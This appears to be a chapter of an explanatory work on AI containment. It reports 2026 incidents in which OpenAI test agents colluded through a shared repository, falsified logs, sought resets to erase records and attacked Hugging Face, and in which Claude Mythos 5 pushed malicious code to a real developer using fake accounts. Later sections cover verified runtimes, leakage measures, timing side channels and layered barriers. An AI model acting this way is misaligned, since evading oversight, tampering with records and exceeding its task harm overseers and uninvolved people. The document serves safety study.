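*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such an agent works. A user's request arrives as text. The runtime, the software around the model, combines the request with a list of available tools and the results so far. The model reads this text and writes reasoning and a command, such as a web search. The runtime carries out the command, adds the result to the text and passes the updated text back to the model. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies.

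The runtime also controls what the agent may do, when it retries a failed step and what it remembers. In the strictest designs, the model gets information about these settings only if the runtime includes it in the model's input text. The "Cartesian cut" is this interface between the learned model and the engineered software. It resembles the pair of tapes that connect Hutter's two machines, except that engineers write this interface in code and can change it, while Hutter's boundary is an assumption in a mathematical model.

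According to the paper, the split has real benefits. Human writing records solutions that people have found, so a model trained on it starts with a lot of practical knowledge. The model can pass calculations to ordinary programs whose results are easy to check. Because its commands have to cross the interface as text, developers can log them, withhold tools, limit how often the model acts and monitor it without retraining it.

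There are also drawbacks. A small change in how the runtime formats its text can change the agent's behavior. A badly designed runtime can hide some of a model's ability until a minor fix suddenly reveals it. The reasoning a model writes down may also be a plausible story rather than the real cause of its behavior, which matters for most of the evidence below.

Developers can strengthen the cut or remove it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists Scientist AI among the "bounded services", which give advice while people keep the power to act. People may still be persuaded by the advice or rely on it too much. At the other extreme, integrated agents would learn to manage their own memory and decisions. They might cope better with unfamiliar situations but would be harder to audit.

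A model can learn about its runtime even when the two are strongly separated. The model may have read about similar software during training, and an agent that can run commands can explore the computer that runs them.

### Knowing, recognising and using

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is, how it runs and its circumstances. It involves at least three abilities, and a system can have one without the others. Suppose the clerk in the locked-room example grades the computer's forecasts only on Mondays. The computer might be able to state this when asked. It might also recognise from the wording of a question that today is a grading day. And it might use that knowledge to forecast more carefully.

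Careful Monday forecasts wouldn't prove that the system had any of these abilities. If training rewarded care only on Mondays, it could have produced the habit without the system representing grading at all.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark, tested language models with more than 13,000 questions and short instructions about themselves and their circumstances. It predates agents that work for days at a time, but two incidents in July 2026 provide evidence about such agents. One led to experiments that distinguish a model's statements from its actions.

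### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

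Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts).

OpenAI had provided the repository so that agents could install software, but it also served as what Lampson called a storage channel. Many of the agents that misused it had been given impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

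Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag illegitimately. They considered an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag this way, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI had not set one up. According to METR, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by simply submitting the flags.

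The agents also reasoned about where the records of their behavior were. Some realised that they could edit log files on the computer they were using, but that this wouldn't change the text in the model's memory, and concluded that a scorer would probably rely on a different record. At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 percent succeeded in falsifying some entries, though the investigators found only small tests. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that an AI might falsify its test results without any connection to the outside.

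The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. METR doesn't know why. Training may have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning.

Some agents discovered that others had exactly the same task and called them "exact duplicates". One handed its notes to a duplicate with a much larger budget. The duplicate chose a name to distinguish itself from its predecessor, then directed the work of hundreds of other agents. These agents were dividing up work among near-copies of themselves, and Demski and Garrabrant had earlier discussed copies as a puzzle for theories of agency.

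The shared messages also made resets less effective. Some agents tried to trigger a reset of their own working environment to erase incriminating records. A reset would also have returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but its messages to the others would have remained. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's oracle could be reset safely only if it had left no such messages outside.

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to find solutions to their tasks. The agents hoped that records of other test runs stored there would contain clues. One of the main coordinators also hoped that Hugging Face's computers might help run the test itself, though the investigators could find no reason for this hope. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it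 to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might partly explain why they joined.

The evidence has large gaps. A large group of agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped suddenly early on 12 July, so nobody knows what their final submissions would have been. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest used an experimental model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators couldn't question it or replay its decisions. Their work did not cover how its training had produced this behavior.

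### Mythos 5 and a developer it took for a persona

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July while testing models that had to retrieve protected data on simulated computer networks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, across ten runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

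Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Mythos 5 therefore didn't have to break through a barrier to reach the internet. In 9 of its 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of its assignment. That limit existed only in its instructions and in what it could infer about the test.

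In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. Another developer noticed and raised the alarm, but Mythos 5 kept trying until its run ended. The project's developer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

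In the transcript, Mythos 5 is inconsistent about whether its setting is real. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, it first ruled out a method because of the real-world harm it would cause, then went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on. Yet it also referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the test. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI researchers who were not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

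Anthropic found similar confusion in four other incidents, in which a testing partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Those models were wrong about their setting at least partly because the people running the test had misinformed them. AISI's researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5's mistake about its setting was reasonable, and whether correcting it would have made any difference.

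### Asking the model and letting it act

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, answered this by rerunning the decision with different information. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software running it periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers made such a summary of the history up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

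Starting from each edited summary, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the developer and the limits of its task, and separately let it continue working for up to 50 turns. Both versions of the model had the same information, so missing facts couldn't explain a difference between them. Another program invented realistic responses to the model's commands, and nothing the model did reached the real internet. The researchers also varied which pieces of information they added and averaged the results.

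After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they found worrying. It is worrying, but the other 22 runs show that the model could change course because of something in its summary. An instruction stopped it most of the time, while a long list of facts that implied the same conclusion did not.

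Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

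A model may act against its own answers because it never considers the question while it is working. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, since the models in those runs attacked despite that reasoning.

The researchers' explanation is "motivated reasoning", in which the desired conclusion determines how the model treats the evidence. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked about the developer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the developer was an AI because the project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made the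 attack acceptable. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the underlying motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but say this is difficult to analyse. Their evidence is what the models wrote, and they lacked detailed information about the training. The replays may also have been affected by starting just before the attack, when the summary already described a plan under way. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early made attacks less common, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

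Anthropic ran its own replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. All four models had the same record of the situation, so the difference must lie in how they used it.

### Recognising a test

To find out how common the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking tests they had created. In each test, the model had a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether it attacked an outside party, such as a developer whose software the target might use. Because everything the models encountered was simulated, the researchers could compare the models' statements about the setting with the truth.

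| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was usually right about its surroundings. The other models were much less reliable. Most of them considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated in a majority of runs, but they more often stated that the services were real. A model could call the same service both simulated and real in one run. Mythos 5 had treated a real developer as part of a simulation in the earlier setting, but here it often made the opposite mistake and accepted simulated websites as real.

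A model might recognise a simulation without recognising what it is for. If it knew that GitHub was fake but supposed that the researchers wanted to measure its hacking skill, attacking would seem harmless and perhaps even helpful. The model could then look more dangerous than it would be in real use. If it realised that they were checking whether it would respect the limits of its task, it would have a reason to hold back, which could make it look safer.

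Mythos 5 rarely raised the second possibility by itself, but it could often work it out when asked. Its chain of thought mentioned that the task might be a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45 percent of the time.

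The 2 percent may also be too low, because models don't always write down their suspicions. In safety testing of Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of reasoning about tests and grading, some of it unspoken. Researchers can look for unspoken suspicion in a network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 2 percent, because it comes from a different model and different tests.

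Models had been getting better at recognizing tests for some time. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic had already found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was far better than its predecessors at telling when it was being tested. In AISI's experiments, the Claude models released after Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did and attacked much less.

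According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to this improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. The data fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change how strongly a model suspects a test while keeping its task and opportunities the same, for instance by making the simulation more convincing.

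The attack rates are also hard to interpret without the models' reasons. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A model that stopped because it couldn't create an account might go further if it could create one.

### Crossing a boundary with or without a model of it

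The evolved radio picked up signals from nearby computers without representing them. An AI agent could likewise get out of a test by trying commands until one worked. Its escape would show that the box had a security flaw, but not that the agent knew it was in a box.

Researchers can leave the boundary as it is and change only what they tell the agent about it. If the agent relies on a model of the boundary, it should alter its plan before trying anything, whereas an agent that just repeats what has worked will carry on until an attempt fails. Researchers can also ask an agent to predict what would happen in a part of the system it has never touched, such as whether a log would survive a restart.

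If the agent's plan changes in the way the new information implies, that is good evidence that it has a model of its situation. If the plan doesn't change, the result is ambiguous. Mythos 5 kept attacking after it received the correct information, and an observer who saw only its actions might have concluded that it didn't understand its situation. Its answers to direct questions showed that it could understand, but this knowledge had little influence on what it did.

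An AI's false beliefs about its test can be even stronger evidence that it models the test. The OpenAI agents worked hard to deceive a scorer that didn't exist, so feedback from that scorer couldn't have taught them to do so. Training on other tasks might have given them a general habit of hiding their cheating, but that doesn't easily explain why they warned newcomers against seeing a flag too early. That precaution makes sense only if something will later search the transcript for the flag's first appearance, which is what the agents had inferred from the ExploitGym paper. They were acting on a detailed but incorrect model of their test.

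This is strong evidence against the "no self-model" claim for present-day agents, since that claim covers a system's containment and the effects of its outputs as well as its hardware. The debate over whether training a pure predictor would create a self-model matters less for these agents, because their tasks give them evidence about their surroundings and uses for it.

However, the agents mostly modeled software and procedures, such as logs, resets, budgets and scoring rules. An agent may learn little about the chips it runs on by exploring, because its commands often run on a different machine from the one running the model.

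Nobody can now repeat the Hugging Face episode with the experimental model that carried out most of it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI has released it publicly. Researchers could give it the same impossible tasks in a sealed simulation, showing some agents the original ExploitGym paper and others a version that leaves out any suggestion that a scorer reads transcripts. If only the agents with the original tried to hide what they had done, their beliefs about the test would be the cause.

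## How much of a containment boundary can be measured or proved?

The agents in the July incidents acted through a runtime, the software that carries out a model's commands. Nobody can prove much about what a large language model will do next, but a runtime is ordinary code, and computer scientists have methods for proving properties of code. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses these methods to prove limits on a runtime that hold whatever the AI does.

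### A proof that assumes nothing about the AI's aims

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking each step of the proof. The proof covers every input in the specification, not only those that somebody has tested.

In Moon and Varshney's method, the designers first fix the kinds of action that the runtime accepts, such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no contents, specified only to return an action of a permitted kind. The verifier therefore has to check the runtime against every such action. Even a deceptive AI, or one with a complete plan of its box, could only return one of those actions, so the proof doesn't need the "no self-model" claim.

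An AI's action may cause a boundary event, such as the opening of a file. A policy is a rule Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false of each step, where s is the runtime's state before the step, a is the AI's action, e is the event and s′ is the state afterwards. For example, a policy can require that the runtime open no file outside a particular folder. Whether a forecast is honest depends on what the answer means, so a policy of this kind can't require honesty.

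The proof compares two descriptions of the runtime, a simple model and a detailed one that is closer to the real code. The soundness theorem has two premises:

- **Abstract safety:** every step of the simple model satisfies the policy, for every possible sequence of actions.
- **Refinement:** the two models start in matching states. From then on, for every step the detailed model takes, the simple model can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching final state. If the simple step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed one.

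Every step of the detailed model therefore satisfies the policy, whatever the AI chooses. The proof applies to any AI and any run of the detailed model. Because the starting states match, we can use refinement to build, step by step, a matching run of the simple model with the same actions. By abstract safety, every step of that matching run satisfies the policy, and by refinement, so does every step of the original run.

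### Two actions and one policy

Suppose the forecasting computer in the locked room runs an AI with only two actions, Read(file) and Print(number). The policy allows the runtime to open only files in the "weather" folder.

In the simple model, Read opens a file if it is in that folder and otherwise does nothing. Print prints the number. There are endless file names and numbers but only two kinds of action, so checking abstract safety takes two short arguments, one showing that Read never opens a forbidden file and one showing that Print never opens a file.

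The detailed model describes what the program actually does. Suppose a programmer has made it open the file before checking the folder. If the AI asks for the staff rota, the program opens it in the detailed model but does nothing in the simple model. The events don't match, so refinement fails and the verifier rejects the proof. Once the programmer puts the check first, both premises hold and the theorem applies.

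Neither model includes the time at which the AI prints its answer. Like the yes-or-no oracle, the AI can send an extra bit by printing its forecast of 1,900 after either two seconds or three. Both models record the same event in either case, "printed 1,900", and no forbidden file has been opened. Abstract safety and refinement still hold, and the theorem is still true of the models, but the inference from the models to the real room fails.

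Moon and Varshney take that step in a separate corollary, which needs a further premise they call effect exclusivity. Every external effect available to the AI must pass through the runtime's fixed set of actions, and the model must represent it as an event. The delay violates this premise because it is an external effect with no event of its own in the model.

Effect exclusivity is the closed-channels claim written as an explicit condition. Hutter's model built the claim in by giving the agent only one tape to write on, but here the engineers have to make it true. They could hold back every answer until exactly five seconds have passed and include the time of printing in the event, but the model would then need to describe the clock, and it would still leave out the flickering street lamp.

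The guarantee leaves out the operating system and the hardware for the same reason. The models contain no kernel (the core of an operating system), processor or power supply, so a fault in any of these could cause an effect with no matching event, or change the verified program itself. The proof therefore assumes that nothing interferes with the computation, much as BoMAI's proof did. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether answers are true. A policy could require a forecast to be between 0 and 5,000, but a false forecast of 1,900 would still satisfy it.

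The policy itself may be badly written. On many computers, two dots in a file's address mean "go up one folder", so "weather/../staff/rota" leads to the "staff" folder even though it begins with "weather". A policy meant to allow only the "weather" folder would permit this address if it checked only the beginning. The lemma Moon and Varshney print for their own case also tests whether each recorded address starts with the permitted folder, so it protects other folders only if something else handles addresses like this one.

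### What the proof covered in PocketFlow

PocketFlow is a very small framework for building AI agents. The verified version accepts four kinds of action, and its policy lets an agent read files only inside a chosen workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Moon and Varshney applied the method to two agents built with PocketFlow, one that reads files and one that searches documents. In four runs, Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepted every final proof. Checking each path through an agent took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

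Claude models wrote most of the specifications and proofs. A model that can see the code may write a safety property that only describes what the code already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that wrote the property. They also deliberately damaged each proof in two ways and required Dafny to reject both versions.

These checks missed a flaw in a specification for the document-searching agent. The agent was supposed to read only approved documents, but the template for the safety property had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the model wasn't given the code, it recorded document reads in the tool-call field, so the policy restricted them. When it was given the code, it identified the mismatch and left the field empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls to check, and nothing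 restricted which documents the agent could read. This specification passed every check, and Dafny verified it.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to the running software. Dafny translates the verified program into Python, and the theorem doesn't cover Python's own behavior. Moon and Varshney tested the Python version with permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. Before the verified code runs, a parser has to turn the model's text into an action, and the proof assumes that the parser is correct. If text exploited a bug in the parser, the attack would succeed before the policy applied.

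A wider set of permitted actions gives a weaker guarantee. If one of those actions is "run any command", the policy can do little more than allow or forbid commands altogether. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed to run commands to do their hacking tasks. A verified runtime with OpenAI's software repository on its approved list would also have let their messages through, unless someone had written a policy about what agents could store there.

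### How far down proofs reach

Until recently, verification took too much work to be practical for most of the software beneath a runtime. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel kept as small as possible). Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that a processor runs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The work took a few weeks.

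The properties proved here are narrower than those of seL4, whose proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 small test programs built from the libraries each finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. This removes a common way of breaking into software, but a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers.

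The library proofs also assume that programs do one thing at a time, that memory is fixed in size, and that the RISC-V processor and Linux operating system behave as modelled. The real Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 distinct flaws in it that could give an ordinary program greater powers over the machine. An attacker could exploit the kernel even if the library met its specification.

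Proofs exist for lower levels. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, completed a proof that seL4 on AArch64, a common type of Arm processor, stops one application from learning another's information without permission. This is very close to a closed-channels claim about programs that share a computer, and it too depends on a list of assumptions. For hardware, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked proofs of the security properties of a processor architecture that restricts which parts of memory each piece of code can use. Such proofs are valuable because any flaw in the design would be present in every chip that followed it.

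A proof about a chip's design can't rule out electrical effects in the physical chip like those that Thompson's evolved circuit exploited. A manufacturer can inspect and test chips for such effects.

Tools that check other software can have flaws of their own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a bug in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's low-level software before it runs. The bug could have let unchecked software through. The same research found bugs in the compiler for the programming language Rust and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

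Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. In that research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered 1 of 21 known bugs when given only the source code, and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 15. The theorem covers both models equally, but its effect exclusivity condition has to hold on a real computer full of unverified software, and a model that finds more bugs is more likely to find a way to violate that condition.

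An AI could also help build its own container. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small program checks the proof and rejects any invalid step. A lab could therefore use proofs from an AI it didn't trust, but it couldn't safely let that AI choose what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications and models. According to Inc. Russia, Proofcraft's founders, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, similarly warn that AI-written specifications can create a false sense of security. PocketFlow's empty tool-call field is a small example of this problem.

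### Measuring how much a boundary leaks

A proof classifies each effect as permitted or forbidden, and it can't include effects that nobody has modeled. Another approach is to accept that every real boundary leaks and measure how much. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed a definition that makes this measurement possible. He was mainly interested in living things, such as a cell inside its membrane, but listed AI boxing among the problems the definition might help with.

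Critch divides the world into four parts. For the computer in the locked room, the inside V is its memory and processor, the active boundary A is the line to the printer, the passive boundary P is the line from the keyboard, and the environment E is everything else. A and P together are a Markov blanket if they carry all the influence between the inside and the environment. The blanket is "directed" because A carries influence outward and P carries it inward, and "approximate" because some influence may bypass both.

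The measure of leakage uses conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z). This is the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. With a prime marking the next moment in time, the two leaks are

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration is the information the surroundings contain about the inside beyond what the printer line and the surroundings' earlier state already provided. If it is zero, the closed channels condition holds. Infiltration is the surroundings' influence on the computation beyond what came through the keyboard. If it is zero, the untouched computation condition holds. Critch averages each quantity over time or takes its maximum.

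Suppose the computer's load is either heavy or light in each hour, independently of what it prints and of earlier hours. A neighbor who watches the street lamp can identify the load with 90 percent accuracy, whether it is heavy or light. If the load is heavy in half of all hours, the lamp leaks about 0.53 bits an hour, or nearly 13 bits a day. If it is heavy in only 1 percent of hours, the lamp leaks about 0.025 bits an hour.

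Measuring the second case during normal operation could make the lamp look harmless, even though an AI that could choose its load could make it heavy half the time and leak 21 times as much through the same wiring. To find out how much the lamp could leak, an engineer would have to vary the load on purpose and measure the response. This gives an upper limit for a known channel, but not for one that nobody has thought to measure.

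Critch's variables describe the world in complete detail, which makes the definition hard to apply to a real machine. Heat from the processor changes the motion of air molecules throughout the room, so the true exfiltration is never zero and no instrument could measure all of it. Critch left simplified versions of the variables for later work. Engineers would have to choose which features of the environment to measure, and information could still leak through any they left out.

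The definition also requires a living system to act in ways that preserve its own boundary, as a cell does when it repairs its membrane. This requirement fits a boxed AI less well, because the box has to keep working even if the AI would prefer that it didn't. The leakage measures still make sense without the requirement, but the survival of an organism's boundary gives little reason to expect a boundary around an unwilling AI to survive.

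### Objections to Markov-blanket boundaries

Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind Cartesian frames, praised the proposal in a comment but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. Some of its features might be under the control of both sides or neither. For example, the computer changes the load on a power cable, and the mains changes the voltage. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more. Garrabrant thought this was possible but too approximate. He also objected to describing the agent as one thing that persists through a sequence of moments.

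*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents a more basic objection from Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is usually a fixed set of points in a diagram of causes and effects. If the diagram represents physics, each point is a place at a particular time, and the same laws apply everywhere. Nothing in the diagram marks where an agent will be, so drawing a blanket around a moving animal would require first knowing where it went.

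Demski later stopped endorsing the post, in response to John Wentworth. In a comment under *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Wentworth accepts the objection to fixed sets of points but argues that a blanket can be any variable that makes the two sides statistically independent. Such a variable could follow something that moves, although Wentworth could not fully explain how. Most of this problem goes away for a computer bolted to the floor, but not for a program that a data center moves between machines. The operators would have to know where the program was running before they could measure its leaks.

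*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that researchers have confused a mathematical tool for inference with a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. The builders of a box could make the same mistake, because A and P can form a perfect blanket in a model that leaves out the lamp. Leakage measurements are therefore useful for containment only if they are taken in the real room.

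### Several imperfect barriers

Moon and Varshney recommend layered barriers, as Babcock and colleagues did, because no single barrier is certain to hold. They suggest combining a verified runtime, which blocks forbidden actions at the interface, with a sandbox, which limits the damage if an AI gets around the runtime through a bug.

The benefit of adding layers depends on how independently they fail. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of getting through each of three layers, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through all three. If there is also a 2 percent chance that one flaw opens all three, the total risk rises to about 2.1 percent, almost all of it from the shared flaw. Sandboxes that rely on the same Linux kernel could easily share such a flaw. Moon and Varshney mention one called Copy Fail, which was in the kernel for nearly a decade before researchers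 disclosed it in April 2026.

Engineers can reduce this risk by splitting a system into isolated parts and giving each part only the permissions it needs. Shimizu (2026), in *日本企業がサーバーに侵入されまくっている現状を鑑み、「絶対無敵を目指すOS」を作ってみた*, describes a web server built this way on seL4, with five parts. The part that holds the encryption key can't connect freely to the internal servers, and the part that connects to those servers can't read the key. An attacker who took over the part that interprets web requests could neither read the key nor connect freely to the internal servers. But all five parts rely on the same kernel and processor.

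Layers also give operators time to notice an attack. Suppose each attempt on a barrier has a 1 percent chance of success. An AI that can try 500 times without anyone noticing will almost certainly get through. If a detector has a 20 percent chance of catching each failed attempt, and shuts the system down as soon as it catches one, the AI's chance of ever getting through falls to about 5 percent. The detector has to be out of the AI's reach, since some of the OpenAI agents falsified records they could reach.

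Adding layers reduces the risk only for routes that the layers block. A verified runtime and a sandbox don't block heat or radio waves, so stopping those takes physical barriers such as BoMAI's vacuums and Faraday cage. Every layer has to let the printed answer out, so adding more layers, even perfect ones, would not stop a forecast that sends drivers rushing to filling stations.
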